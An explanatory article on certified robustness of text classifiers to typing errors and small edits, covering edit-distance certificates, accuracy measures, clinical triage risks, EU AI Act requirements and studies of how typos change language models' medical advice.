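# Certified protection against small text changes for classifiers in safety-critical use

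## What are text classifiers, small text changes and certificates?

A text classifier is a model that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to a text. Spam filters are text classifiers, and so are programs that sort patients' messages by urgency or screen the prompts that people send to a chatbot. Many are neural networks trained on labelled examples, and a change that a reader would hardly notice, such as a typing error, can switch the label they assign. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no change within a stated limit can switch the label of a given text. Researchers first studied the problem in image classifiers, where tiny alterations to a picture produced wrong labels. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples, and they built certificates for images before turning to language. Attacks on text classifiers followed. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) trace certificates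 for text in *CERT-ED* back to 2019, when two groups proved that certain classifiers withstood the replacement of words by synonyms.

Suppose a clinic uses a classifier to label the messages patients type into its website as URGENT or ROUTINE. One patient writes "severe chest pain since noon". The clinic and all its scores below are hypothetical, but the counts of texts are calculated from that message.

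### Tokens, scores and the margin

Software first splits the text into tokens, which can be characters, words or pieces of words. The patient's message has 28 tokens if split into characters, including the four spaces, and five if split into words. Many current models keep common words whole and split unusual strings into pieces, so "pain" may be one token while the typo "pian" becomes "pi" and "an". The model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and uses the embeddings to compute a score for each label. It outputs the label with the highest score.

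Suppose the message scores 0.81 for URGENT and 0.19 for ROUTINE. The margin is the highest score minus the second highest, here 0.62. *Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) writes the margin as a function of the text, equal to the score of one label minus the score of a rival. The label doesn't change as long as this difference stays above zero for every rival.

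A margin measures a label's lead in score, but even a wide margin doesn't show how much one edit can change the scores. If "pain" were misspelled as "pian", the clinic's classifier might return 0.45 for URGENT and 0.55 for ROUTINE, reducing the margin for URGENT from 0.62 to minus 0.10. Turning a margin into a guarantee requires a limit on how much the scores can change per edit, and methods for computing certificates provide such limits in different ways.

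The classifier can make two kinds of error. If it marks an urgent message ROUTINE, this is a missed urgent message, and a patient with chest pain waits in the ordinary queue. If it marks a routine message URGENT, this is a false alarm, which takes a few minutes of a nurse's time. Staff can adjust the balance between these errors by changing the threshold, which is the URGENT score a message must exceed to be treated as URGENT. If they lower it from 0.5 to 0.3, they catch more emergencies but also get more false alarms.

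The threshold also affects how far a score can move before the label changes. The chest-pain message scores 0.81, so its score can fall by 0.31 before the label changes to ROUTINE under the old threshold, and by 0.51 under the new one. However, a routine message now needs a smaller increase in its score to become a false alarm. *RS-Del* (2023), a method for certifying sequence classifiers, includes adjustable thresholds so that users can trade error rates and robustness in one class against those in another.

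### Measuring a small change

A perturbation is any change to the input text, accidental or deliberate. An adversarial edit is a perturbation chosen to make the classifier give a wrong label. The most common measure for limiting perturbations to text is edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another.

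The number of edits in a text change depends on whether the unit is a character or a word. Changing "pain" to "pian" takes two character edits, either two substitutions or a deletion and an insertion, but only one word edit, because one word replaces another. Typing "che st" for "chest" takes one character edit, the inserted space, but two word edits, because "che" replaces "chest" and "st" is new. Neither unit always gives the smaller count, so "robust to one edit" has no definite meaning without a unit.

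The tokens used to count edits can differ from the tokens the model reads. In their *CERT-ED* experiments, Huang and colleagues count edits in words separated by spaces, whatever units the classifier uses internally.

Conventions for counting edits also differ. The usual definition of Levenshtein distance allows insertions, deletions and replacements, so replacing a letter counts as one edit and swapping two neighbouring letters counts as two. *Spelling Corrector in Python 3*, a short program that lists every string one edit away from a misspelt word, counts a swap as one edit, so "pian" is at distance one from "pain". *On the Size of Balls and Anticodes of Small Diameter* (Bar-Lev, Etzion and Yaakobi, 2022) uses "Levenshtein distance" for only insertions and deletions, so replacing a letter counts as two edits.

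Hamming distance is a simpler measure that counts the positions at which two texts of equal length differ. It allows only substitutions, so it is undefined between "che st" and "chest", whose lengths differ. Even for texts of equal length, it can be much larger than edit distance. Suppose a patient typing "severe chest pain since noon" misses the first "s" and doubles the last "n", sending "evere chest pain since noonn". That is only two character edits, but the text between them has moved one place to the left, so 26 of the 28 positions now hold a different character. Certificates for word substitutions have a similar limit. As Huang and colleagues point out, they don't cover a text with even one inserted word.

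### Counting the neighbours

How many texts are exactly one character edit away from "severe chest pain since noon"? The alphabet has 27 symbols (the 26 lower-case letters and the space), and every string counts, whether or not it makes sense.

- Substitutions: each of the 28 characters can become any of 26 others, which gives 28 × 26 = 728 texts.
- Insertions: there are 29 gaps, counting both ends, and 27 symbols to put in each, so 783 combinations. Some produce the same text, since a second "v" before the "v" of "severe" looks exactly like a second "v" after it. One such coincidence occurs for each of the 28 characters, which leaves 755.
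- Deletions: 28 characters can go, but removing either "o" from "noon" leaves "non". That makes 27 different texts.

The total is 728 + 755 + 27 = 1,510. Counting swaps as single edits would add 26 more, one for each pair of neighbouring characters that differ.

The number of texts that t insertions can produce from a text of n symbols over an alphabet of q is the sum, for i from 0 to t, of C(n + t, i) × (q − 1)^i, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. For the message, with t = 1, this gives 1 + 29 × 26 = 755. This count does not depend on the text's content. *Minimum size of insertion/deletion/substitution balls* (Pi and Zhang, 2025) gives a new proof of this by matching the insertion neighbours of any text one-to-one with those of a text made of a single repeated symbol. The count for one deletion does depend on content, because it equals the number of runs, which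 are unbroken stretches of the same symbol. The message has 27 runs because "oo" counts as one.

About 1.1 million texts lie two edits away from a message of five words. Two insertions give 1 + 30 × 26 + 435 × 26² = 294,841 texts, and two substitutions give 378 × 26² = 255,528. One insertion and one substitution can be combined in 29 × 28 × 26² = 548,912 ways, but a few per cent of these produce duplicate texts, leaving roughly 530,000. An exact figure takes more work because, as Pi and Zhang show, the count for such mixtures varies with the text. Pairs that involve a deletion add fewer than 40,000.

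Real datasets have longer texts and more symbols. In the experiments of Abad Rocamora and colleagues, a single text had up to 33,742 neighbours at one character edit in one dataset and up to 85,686 in another. Word edits produce even more neighbours. Huang and colleagues assume a vocabulary of 50,265 words. With that vocabulary, the clinic's five-word message has more than half a million neighbours at one word edit: 251,320 by substitution, 301,585 by insertion and 5 by deletion.

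### What a certificate states

Write f(x) for the label that the classifier gives to a text x, and d(x, x′) for the edit distance between x and another text x′ in a stated unit. A certificate of radius r for x is a proof that

f(x′) = f(x) for every text x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ r.

For the chest-pain message, a certificate of radius 1 in characters covers all 1,510 neighbours. The certified radius is the largest r for which a method can issue a certificate on a given text. A radius of 0 covers only the text itself, so it gives no protection against changes. If "pian" changes the message's label to ROUTINE, no correct proof can reach radius 2, because "pian" is at distance two, but radius 1 is still possible. The certified radius can also be smaller than the distance within which the label actually stays the same, because a method may fail to find a proof.

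Two certificates with the same radius can cover different numbers of texts if they use different distances. A radius of 1 covers 728 neighbours of the message under Hamming distance and 1,510 under edit distance. When Huang and colleagues compare methods that use different distances, they therefore also count the texts inside each certificate and call this number the certified cardinality.

Published definitions differ on whether a certificate can have a chance of error and whether the certified label must be correct. Some certificates hold only with a stated probability because the method draws random samples. For example, *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) guarantees its radius with a confidence of at least 1 − α, where α is a small error rate that the user sets in advance. The formula above requires only that the label stay the same, so a wrong label can also be certified.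 Abad Rocamora and colleagues more strictly require the correct label to keep the highest score on every text within the distance.

### Clean, robust and certified accuracy

A certificate applies to one text, so researchers evaluate a classifier as a whole by reporting three measures on a set of test texts with known correct labels. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered texts that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that keep the correct label under every perturbation the threat model allows. A threat model is a statement of who may change the text, in which ways, by how much and with what knowledge of the classifier. Certified accuracy is the share of texts that the classifier labels correctly and for which the method proves a stated radius.

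Five invented test messages show how the three come apart when the limit is one character edit.

| Test message | Right label | Label given | Can one edit change the label? | Certified radius | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| severe chest pain since noon | URGENT | URGENT | no | 1 | clean, robust, certified |
| what time do you open | ROUTINE | ROUTINE | no | 2 | clean, robust, certified |
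| please renew my prescription | ROUTINE | ROUTINE | no | 0 | clean, robust |
| cannot breathe lying down | URGENT | URGENT | yes | 0 | clean |
| left arm numb since breakfast | URGENT | ROUTINE | no | 1 | none |

Clean accuracy is 80% (four out of five), robust accuracy is 60% and certified accuracy is 40%. The prescription request accounts for the difference between robust and certified accuracy, because no single edit changes its label but the method does not prove this. The classifier fails to flag the message about the numb arm as urgent, and no single typing error would correct that label. The message's certificate does not count toward certified accuracy because the label is wrong. If the certificates are sound, certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, which cannot exceed clean accuracy.

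All three figures give a missed urgent message the same weight as a false alarm, which a clinic would not do. In the table, only one of the three urgent messages keeps its correct label no matter which single edit is made, while both routine messages do. A clinic would want the accuracies for each label separately, because an overall robust accuracy of 60% hides the weaker result for urgent messages.

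Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured all three quantities on a small neural network that reads news items character by character and sorts them by topic. They used the first 1,000 test texts of AG-News, a standard dataset, and averaged the results over three training runs. Clean accuracy was 74.80%. With a limit of one character edit, they could run the model on every neighbour of every text, which gave a robust accuracy of 62.07%. Certified accuracy was 38.80%. Roughly 23 in every 100 texts, like the prescription request, were therefore correctly labelled and safe from any single edit but had no proof of it. With a limit of two edits, there were too many neighbours to check one by one, and certified accuracy fell to 13.93%.

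## Where does a changed label cause harm?

The harm from a changed label depends on how the label is used. Suppose a typing error makes the clinic's classifier mark "severe chest pain since noon" ROUTINE. If a nurse reads every message within ten minutes, the mistake does almost no harm, but if the nurse reads only the urgent queue and leaves the rest until Monday, the patient could die.

It therefore makes sense to call a text classifier safety-critical only when its label triggers or withholds an action, a wrong label can lead to serious or irreversible harm, and nobody reads the text between the label and the action. A clinic can take its classifier out of this category without changing the model by having a nurse read both queues promptly. Cutting the nurse's hours can make the classifier safety-critical again.

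Human review often covers only one of the classifier's labels. If staff review only the messages that the classifier flags, they catch false alarms, but nobody sees the cases it misses. The claim that "a human makes the final decision" may therefore be true only for flagged messages.

### Six uses, and who would notice a miss

Here is how the conditions apply to six common uses. The entries describe typical arrangements, and individual services differ.

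| Use | What the label triggers or withholds | Worst result of a missed case | Who might notice in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting patients' messages | a place in the urgent queue | late treatment of an emergency | a nurse, if someone reads the routine queue the same day |
| Coding clinical reports | the date of the next examination | a cancer that doctors find late | a clinician who rereads the reports |
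| Detecting self-harm risk | an alert to a counsellor | a death | possibly nobody |
| Filtering phishing and spam | delivery or quarantine | a stolen password or a fraudulent payment | the recipient, whom the sender is trying to deceive |
| Moderating threats | removal, or a report to the police | violence | the target or a bystander, if they see the post |
| Screening a language model's prompts and answers | a refusal | detailed help with a weapon | nobody before the answer appears |

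In self-harm detection and threat moderation, the harm from a changed label depends heavily on how messages reach reviewers. If a counsellor or moderator reads only what the classifier flags, a message with one altered letter can go unread. User reports are a safeguard for public posts because many people see them, but a private message to a support service may have no other reader.

Most spam that a mail filter misses does little harm, and the recipient at least sees every message that gets through. False alarms can be more serious. A hospital's letter about an appointment may sit in a junk folder, where the patient has no reason to look for it.

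Detailed evidence on clinical reports comes from two NHS trusts, which run public hospitals in England. In *Improving Postpolypectomy Surveillance Decisions Using an Automated Analysis*, Zecevic, De Martino and colleagues (2026) built a tool that recommends when a patient should return after a colonoscopy. Doctors remove polyps, small growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and guidelines set the date of the next examination by the number, size and type of polyps. This information is in two free-text reports, one from the doctor who examined the bowel and one from the laboratory. A language model divides the laboratory report by specimen, matches each specimen to the doctor's findings and extracts the relevant features. A program with fixed rules then computes the recommendation. It treats a patient as high risk, for example, if there are at least two premalignant polyps, one of them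 advanced, or at least five premalignant polyps of any kind.

The tool as a whole is a text classifier, since it takes in reports and returns one of a few fixed recommendations. On past records it gave the correct recommendation for 96 of 100 procedures at the London trust and 93 of 100 at the West Midlands trust. These samples are small, so the error rate in London could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 10% (95% confidence interval). The tool did best on cancer alerts and worst on three-year follow-up.

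If the tool wrongly recommends no follow-up, a patient could go years without an examination that would have found a cancer. Clinicians can inspect the extracted features before they accept a recommendation, and if they do, the tool isn't safety-critical in the strict sense. The existing human process is also unreliable, so a tool with a known error rate may still be better than the practice it replaces. Zecevic and colleagues cite earlier studies in which compliance with the 2020 guidelines ranged from 66.2% to 86.5%, often because nobody updated the plan when the laboratory results arrived. In their own comparison, based on 127 patients, they concluded that the tool would mainly reduce the number of patients who get too little follow-up.

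Little research covers how altered text affects systems like this one. *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* (Balendran, Beji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 publications, only one of which tested adversarial changes to clinical notes. That study substituted medical terms, replaced words and removed adverbs. Nearly all the other work on deliberate attacks concerned images.

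The screening of language models is the clearest case of a classifier acting without a human check. Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which a classifier that needs little compute checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more, which can cause a refusal. The screening continues while the model is writing its answer, so no person could review each decision in time.

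Cunningham and colleagues ran the system in "shadow deployment", on real traffic but with no effect on users. It flagged 0.05% of the traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version. Some of those flags were presumably correct, so false alarms made up at most 0.05% of traffic. The flag rate doesn't measure how many harmful exchanges went through, which Anthropic studied separately by paying people to attack the system. Many steps lie between a chatbot's answer and a working weapon, so one missed exchange would rarely lead to injury. But the possible harm is extreme, and nobody can take back an answer once a user has it.

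### Chatbots that must recognise a question

Researchers who try to prove properties of language software have used two further cases. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) starts from proposed laws that would require a chatbot to disclose that it is not human when a user asks. To comply, the chatbot, or the component that spots such questions, would in theory have to recognise them with 100% accuracy, but users can ask in almost unlimited ways, including "Are you a Robot?", "Aren't you a chatbot?" and "Am I speaking with a person?"

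These questions mean the same thing but aren't all close in edit distance. "Aren't you a chatbot?" is two word edits from "Are you a Robot?", while "Am I speaking with a person?" is five. A certificate of radius 2 in words for "Are you a Robot?" would therefore cover only the first of these. Certificates against small edits can deal with misspelt versions of a known question, but they are poorly suited to the full legal duty.

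The other case is a request for medical advice. Casadio and colleagues give the example "Is it safe to take these painkillers with a glass of wine?" and cite research showing that users overestimate the expertise of such systems. If the chatbot recognises the request, it can give a pharmacist-approved answer or refer the user to a pharmacist. If it doesn't, it may generate its own answer, and the user may act on it within minutes.

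Casadio and colleagues present both examples in an argument about safety-critical applications, but only the medical one clearly fits the strict definition. A user who mistakes a chatbot for a person has been deceived, and the company may face legal consequences, but physical injury is unlikely in most conversations.

Papers arguably use "safety-critical" too loosely, since most text classifiers sort, suggest or rank, and somebody else decides. The European Commission likewise writes in its overview *AI Act* that most AI systems pose limited to no risk. Much of the evidence on certificates also comes from tasks where errors are harmless. The accuracy figures that Abad Rocamora and colleagues reported were for sorting news items by topic, where a wrong label puts a sports story under business.

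Most classifiers don't need certified protection. A company that filters newsletters, for example, has little use for a mathematical proof. The case for protection is stronger when a classifier's advice determines what people look at. A nurse who works through the urgent queue from the top is following the classifier's advice, even if the clinic's policy calls it advisory. A service can check whether a tool is advisory in practice by counting how many of the unflagged messages anyone reads, and how soon.

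### A small error rate at high volume

In this invented example, a national message service receives 10,000 messages a day, of which 300 are urgent. Its classifier labels every message correctly when the spelling is correct, but typing errors change the label of 1% of the urgent messages to ROUTINE. The service therefore misses three urgent cases a day, or 1,095 a year.

Three missed cases are 0.03% of all traffic, so if the service makes no other errors, its accuracy is 99.97%. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because urgent messages are rare. A program that marked every message ROUTINE would be 97% accurate and would miss all 300 emergencies.

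The flip rate should therefore be calculated over urgent messages only. If the service decides it can accept one missed case a month, that rate must be no higher than 1 in 9,000, about ninety times lower than the assumed 1%.

Suppose typing errors also turn 1% of the 9,700 routine messages into false alarms, and a nurse needs three minutes to deal with each one. The service responds to the missed cases by lowering the threshold for URGENT. The table shows the assumed error rates before and after this change, and their consequences for one day.

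| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent messages missed | 1% of 300 = 3 | 0.2% of 300 = 0.6 |
| False alarms | 1% of 9,700 = 97 | 5% of 9,700 = 485 |
| Overall accuracy | 99.0% | 95.1% |
| Nurse time on false alarms | 4 hours 51 minutes | 24 hours 15 minutes |

Lowering the threshold cuts missed cases by four fifths but makes overall accuracy worse, so a manager with a single accuracy target would reverse the change. If the only target were missed cases, the manager would keep lowering the threshold until the nurses could no longer keep up and real emergencies waited behind false alarms in the urgent queue. The service needs a limit on missed cases, based on the harm they cause, and a separate limit on false alarms, based on the staff hours available.

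A service that can tolerate 97 false alarms a day but not three missed emergencies has far more reason to want certificates for urgent messages than for routine ones.

This arithmetic holds only if errors occur at random. Someone who writes phishing mail can try different spellings until one gets through, so a flip rate of 1% averaged over ordinary messages does not protect against that sender.

### What European law requires

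The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on providers of "high-risk" AI systems, including duties on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in Article 15 (European Commission, *Article 15* web page). Paragraph 4 requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, particularly those arising from interaction with people. A patient's typing error is one such error. Paragraph 5 covers outsiders who exploit a system's vulnerabilities to alter its outputs. It calls for measures, "where appropriate", against several kinds of attack, including adversarial examples, described as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

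Neither paragraph states how many edits a classifier must withstand, what failure rate is acceptable or what counts as evidence, and neither mentions a certificate or a formal proof. Paragraph 3 requires providers to declare accuracy levels and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use, but does not require the same for robustness. A clinic could therefore learn how accurate a classifier is on clean text without learning how it handles misspelt messages.

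In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), Nolte and colleagues compared the Act's wording with machine learning research and identified shortcomings that they hope technical standards and measurement methods will address.

Article 15 doesn't bind providers of high-risk systems yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties, and according to the National Law Review it entered into force on 27 July 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, gives the current start dates:

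- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the areas listed in Annex III of the Act, such as critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement and access to essential services
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices

A message-sorting tool that counts as a medical device could fall under the later date. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* explains that the Act defines a system as a safety component of such a product if its maker intends it to perform a safety function, or if its failure may endanger people's health, their safety or property. This comes close to the condition about serious harm, but it doesn't depend on whether anyone checks the output.

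Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 explicitly give human involvement no effect on whether a system is high-risk, and treat human oversight as a duty that comes with the classification. If the final guidelines keep this position, a provider can't avoid Article 15 by calling its classifier advisory. The high-risk category also includes systems that pose no physical danger. Software that sorts CVs is on the Commission's list because it can affect a person's livelihood, but an ordinary mail filter doesn't obviously fall under any Annex III area.

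Technical standards should eventually supply the detail that Article 15 lacks. A provider that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume it meets the corresponding legal duty. The European Commission explains in its *General FAQ* that the presumption applies only after the Commission has reviewed the standard and published the reference in the EU's Official Journal. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, according to the European Parliament's briefing, they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the others.

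Work on robustness is at an early stage. The German standards institute DIN lists 4 August 2026 as the start date of its project for the robustness part on its page *AI trustworthiness framework*. The cybersecurity standard is further along. Its draft went out for comment in May 2026, and publication is planned for 12 January 2027, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* listing.

That draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), has a chapter on verification and testing. Its clauses on adversarial testing cover the choice of relevant attacks and what the tester assumes the attacker knows. Other headings cover red-team exercises and acceptance criteria, and none mentions formal proof. The introduction states that the document "does not provide guarantees against all possible attacks". A certificate wouldn't contradict this, since its guarantee applies only within its radius.

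Providers who want formal proofs can use an international standard, *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2*, which Genorma's entry describes as a methodology for selecting, applying and managing formal methods to prove robustness properties of neural networks. A draft companion, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, covers statistical methods. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, also lists a standard under development for evaluating the accuracy of language-processing systems. The scope of the formal-methods standard covers how to carry out a proof but doesn't require anyone to produce one. A clinic that wants certified protection will therefore have to write it into its contract with the supplier, including the unit of edits, the radius and the share of urgent messages that must have a certificate.

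## How often do ordinary typing errors change the answer?

The message service in the earlier example lost 1% of its urgent cases to typing errors, but that rate was invented. Real rates depend on the model, the task and the number of errors. Most studies report the fall in average accuracy, which can differ a lot from the share of answers that change. In the most relevant study of patients' messages, adding a typo about every six words changed language models' advice on self-care in roughly 7 more cases out of 100 than repeating the original message did. That study used old models and rather crude typos, so the figure may be too high for a current system.

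### What people mistype

Typing slips fall into four kinds, according to Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*. In the chest-pain message they could look like this:

- Replacement: "chesr" for "chest", because R is next to T on the keyboard.
- Insertion: "painn" for "pain".
- Deletion: "svere" for "severe".
- Transposition: "sicne" for "since". People mostly swap letters that they type with different hands.

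The first three are one character edit each, and the swap is two. Zhao and colleagues wrote a program that imitates these slips on the keyboards of 12 languages. It places errors more often in long words and in the middle or end of a word, where people make more of them. On average, English speakers judged 10 of 15 of its altered sentences natural, compared with about 5 of 15 from a simpler program that ignored the keyboard.

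Patients often misspell drug names because they don't know the correct spelling. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) explains that linguists distinguish errors of this kind from slips due to tiredness or carelessness. A patient who thinks "amoxicillin" is spelt "amoxacilin" will make the same two character edits in every message, and so will other patients who spell by ear.

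*Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (Joshi, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found typos in roughly 14% of health-related search queries. Search queries are short, so a message of several paragraphs is presumably more likely to contain at least one.

### How one wrong letter becomes four tokens

The software that splits unusual strings such as "pian" into pieces is called a subword tokenizer. One widely used method, byte pair encoding, builds its tokens by finding the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in a large collection of text, merging that pair into a new token, and repeating this thousands of times. To split a new text, it starts from single characters and applies the merges in the order it learned them.

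Here is what happens to "chest" and "chesr" with an invented list of four merges.

| Merge | "chest" | "chesr" |
|---|---|---|
| start | c, h, e, s, t | c, h, e, s, r |
| s + t | c, h, e, st | c, h, e, s, r |
| c + h | ch, e, st | ch, e, s, r |
| e + st | ch, est | ch, e, s, r |
| ch + est | chest | ch, e, s, r |

The correct word becomes one token and the misspelt word becomes four, because the wrong letter blocks the first merge and every later merge that depends on it. A real tokenizer has far more merges and might produce longer pieces, but a wrong letter blocks merges in the same way. A stray space has a similar effect, since merges normally don't cross a space.

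During training, the model learned an embedding for "chest" from sentences about chests. The pieces "ch", "e", "s" and "r" appear in thousands of unrelated words, so their embeddings carry little information about the body. Sperduti and Moreo report that Benamar and colleagues measured this effect in 2022 with two French language models. Benamar's team took 100 misspelt words from each of three collections of text and compared their tokens with those of the correct spellings, using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The average similarity was 39% for medical text, 27% for emails and 19% for legal text.

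Unfamiliar tokens don't necessarily change the label. The model also uses the surrounding words, and "severe", "pain" and "since noon" are intact. The training text of large models probably includes many common misspellings.

### Early results and current models

In 2007, Agarwal and colleagues found that errors in up to 40% of words did surprisingly little harm to programs that sorted documents by topic. They suggested that many of the damaged words carried little information and that enough useful ones remained. A five-word message is much less likely to have enough useful words left after such errors.

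In 2018, Belinkov and Bisk drew wide attention to the problem by testing several machine translation systems on text with artificial errors. The output quality of each system fell markedly. Real misspellings, taken from Wikipedia edits and language learners' corrected work, did less damage. Later tests found large drops in performance in the language models of the time. In one 2021 test, RoBERTa lost 33% of its accuracy in text classification.

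Newer models seem to handle typos better on some classification tasks. Zhao and colleagues tested 18 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families. With one typo for every ten words, the Qwen models' scores hardly changed on a task that asked whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. But the same rate of typos cut their scores on multiple-choice questions about a passage from just over 50 to about 45. Choosing one of four answers is also classification, so the result on sentence pairs doesn't hold for every task with fixed labels.

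The models also handled simulated keyboard slips better than random letter changes, perhaps because their training text contained real typos. A test that uses random letter changes will therefore tend to overstate the harm from ordinary typing errors.

### Changed advice to patients

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, altered patients' messages in nine ways that did not change the medical content. They added typos and extra spaces, and changed gender markers, tone, punctuation and capital letters. They used 61 invented cancer cases with patients' questions and 147 health questions from Reddit. They tested GPT-4, Llama-3-70B, Llama-3-8B and Palmyra-Med, a model for medical text. All four models date from 2024 or earlier.

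Each model answered each message three times, and another program identified whether each answer advised the patient to manage at home, visit a clinician, or get a test or other resource. The models' answers were partly random, so the same message could get different advice each time. The researchers therefore subtracted this inconsistency from their results.

MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reported the main finding as a 7 to 9% increase in suggestions to self-manage, but in the paper's own table, the figures of about 7% are for advice that changed in either direction, and the shift towards self-care was smaller. All values below are percentage points above ordinary inconsistency.

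| Advice on managing at home | Typos | Extra spaces |
|---|---|---|
| Changed in either direction | 7.01 ± 3.18 | 6.40 ± 2.76 |
| Changed towards managing at home | 0.96 ± 2.64 | 3.55 ± 2.74 |
| Changed towards managing at home although clinicians' answers called for more care | 1.79 ± 1.59 | 3.09 ± 1.67 |

With typos, the overall shift towards self-care is too small to distinguish from chance. In the last row, which is the most relevant to safety, typos and extra spaces both had a statistically significant effect. That row covers only the cases for which the researchers had a clinician's answer, so its figures can't be subtracted from those in the row above.

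The errors were frequent and not very realistic. The typo program inserted or replaced letters at 3% of positions, which would put about one error in the clinic's 28-character message. The paper's example turns "past few days" into "pastV feWw days", but people rarely type a capital V there by accident. A further run with the models' randomness switched off is hard to interpret because the paper's text and table disagree. In the text, the baseline rate of change is assumed to be zero and the average rate is 24%, but the table lists 24% for the baseline and 24.8% for typos.

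MIT News quotes the senior author, Marzyeh Ghassemi, as saying that follow-up work found models fragile to changes that do not affect clinicians in the same way. However, *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared models with 36 medical students only on changes of gender, style and format, so it provides no human baseline for typing errors. The students also agreed with one another less often than the models did, so a model that sometimes changes its advice may still be more consistent than a group of people.

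### Is a model robust if 44% of results get worse?

Joshi and colleagues came to a more reassuring conclusion. They tested a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT, an older model trained on biomedical text. All three had to identify the sentiment of tweets and sort medical abstracts by type of disease, and two also had to answer questions about medical notes. The researchers added typos, replaced words with others that sound alike, or deleted words, each at three levels.

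Of 270 results, 38 improved, 113 were stable, 104 fell by between 5% and 50%, and 15 fell by more than half. The researchers describe the models as notably robust because, contrary to their expectations, more than half of the results were stable or improved, and because few fell by more than half. But 119 results, or 44%, got worse by more than 5%.

Both descriptions fit the numbers, and the choice between them depends on the use. A fall of 6% is tolerable for a program that summarises trends in patient feedback, but a triage service couldn't call that robust. Even "stable" is too loose a standard for triage, because a classifier whose accuracy fell from 90% to 86% would still count as stable, although it would make 40 more errors on a test set of 1,000 texts.

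The total of 270 also overstates the evidence. The study has only 72 combinations of model, task, type of change and level, each scored with three or four measures that tend to move together. Of the 24 combinations for typos, four improved, 11 were stable, nine fell and none collapsed. All the collapses in this count came from deleted words.

The researchers describe these typo levels as 10%, 30% and 50% of characters, far more than in ordinary typing. Even the lowest level would put about three errors into "severe chest pain since noon". A model that stays stable at these levels would probably handle an occasional typo, at least on average.

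Some of the improvements are not reassuring either. The dataset labelled one abstract about gallbladder cancer "digestive system disease", but the model classified it as a neoplasm (a tumour). When the researchers altered "carcinoma" or "cancer", the model switched to the dataset's label, so the score rose only because the change had corrupted the most important word in the text.

### Typing errors in reports and recognition errors in dictation

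In their study of colonoscopy reports, Zecevic and colleagues used a more realistic amount of noise, one to five errors per report. They swapped neighbouring letters, deleted and inserted characters, split words and changed capitals, deliberately including errors in key terms such as "polyp" and "adenoma". The F1 score, which combines the share of extracted items that are correct with the share of correct items that the model finds, fell only modestly. The errors affected extraction of polyp size most and had little effect on specimen type and diagnosis.

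This is encouraging for long reports, where the same finding often appears in several places. Polyp size is a weak point because a number lacks this redundancy. If "12 mm" loses its first digit, the remaining "2 mm" doesn't look misspelt. The tool's fixed rules use size to decide whether a polyp is advanced, so one wrong number can change the date of the next examination. Many other extraction errors would leave the date unchanged, so the F1 score of the extracted fields doesn't measure the share of recommendations that change.

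Dictation causes a similar problem with whole words. When speech recognition software gets a word wrong, it usually writes another correctly spelt word, so its errors don't break up into odd tokens. In *Beyond WER*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) added background noise to recordings of 272 simulated consultations. A speech recogniser transcribed the recordings, and a language model turned each transcript into a structured note with one of three triage labels.

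With quiet, steady noise, the word error rate rose only from 16.54% to 17.25%, but the share of notes with a high-risk error doubled from 13.6% to 27.2%, according to another language model that compared the notes with references checked by physicians. In one example, one changed word turned "the last two hours" into "the last two days", which makes a sudden pain look like an old one.

The triage label differed from the clean-audio label in 19 of these 272 consultations (7%). Dangerous changes occurred even with background speech at its quietest setting, where six consultations newly received a label less urgent than the correct one. At the loudest setting, 21 did.

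### What an average can hide

Suppose a classifier labels 950 of 1,000 messages correctly, including all 30 urgent ones. Typing errors then turn 12 correct labels into wrong ones and 10 wrong labels into correct ones. Accuracy falls only from 95.0% to 94.8%, even though 22 labels have changed. If six of the 12 new errors are in urgent messages, the classifier now misses a fifth of the urgent messages.

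Gourabathina and colleagues found a milder version of this. Overall accuracy on the patients' messages did not change, but harmful reductions in care became more common.

A clinic should therefore ask its supplier for the flip rate among urgent messages, measured with ordinary typing errors. The supplier should state how many errors it added and what kinds, because a rate measured with one typo per message is a poor guide to messages with ten. The clinic also needs the share of urgent messages that the classifier misses when the spelling is perfect, because a classifier that marks every message ROUTINE would have a flip rate of zero.

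### Do typing errors call for certificates?

A certificate covers every text within its radius, including the worst case. Ordinary typing errors are random rather than chosen to do harm, so a service can estimate how often they change the classifier's answer by testing a sample of them.

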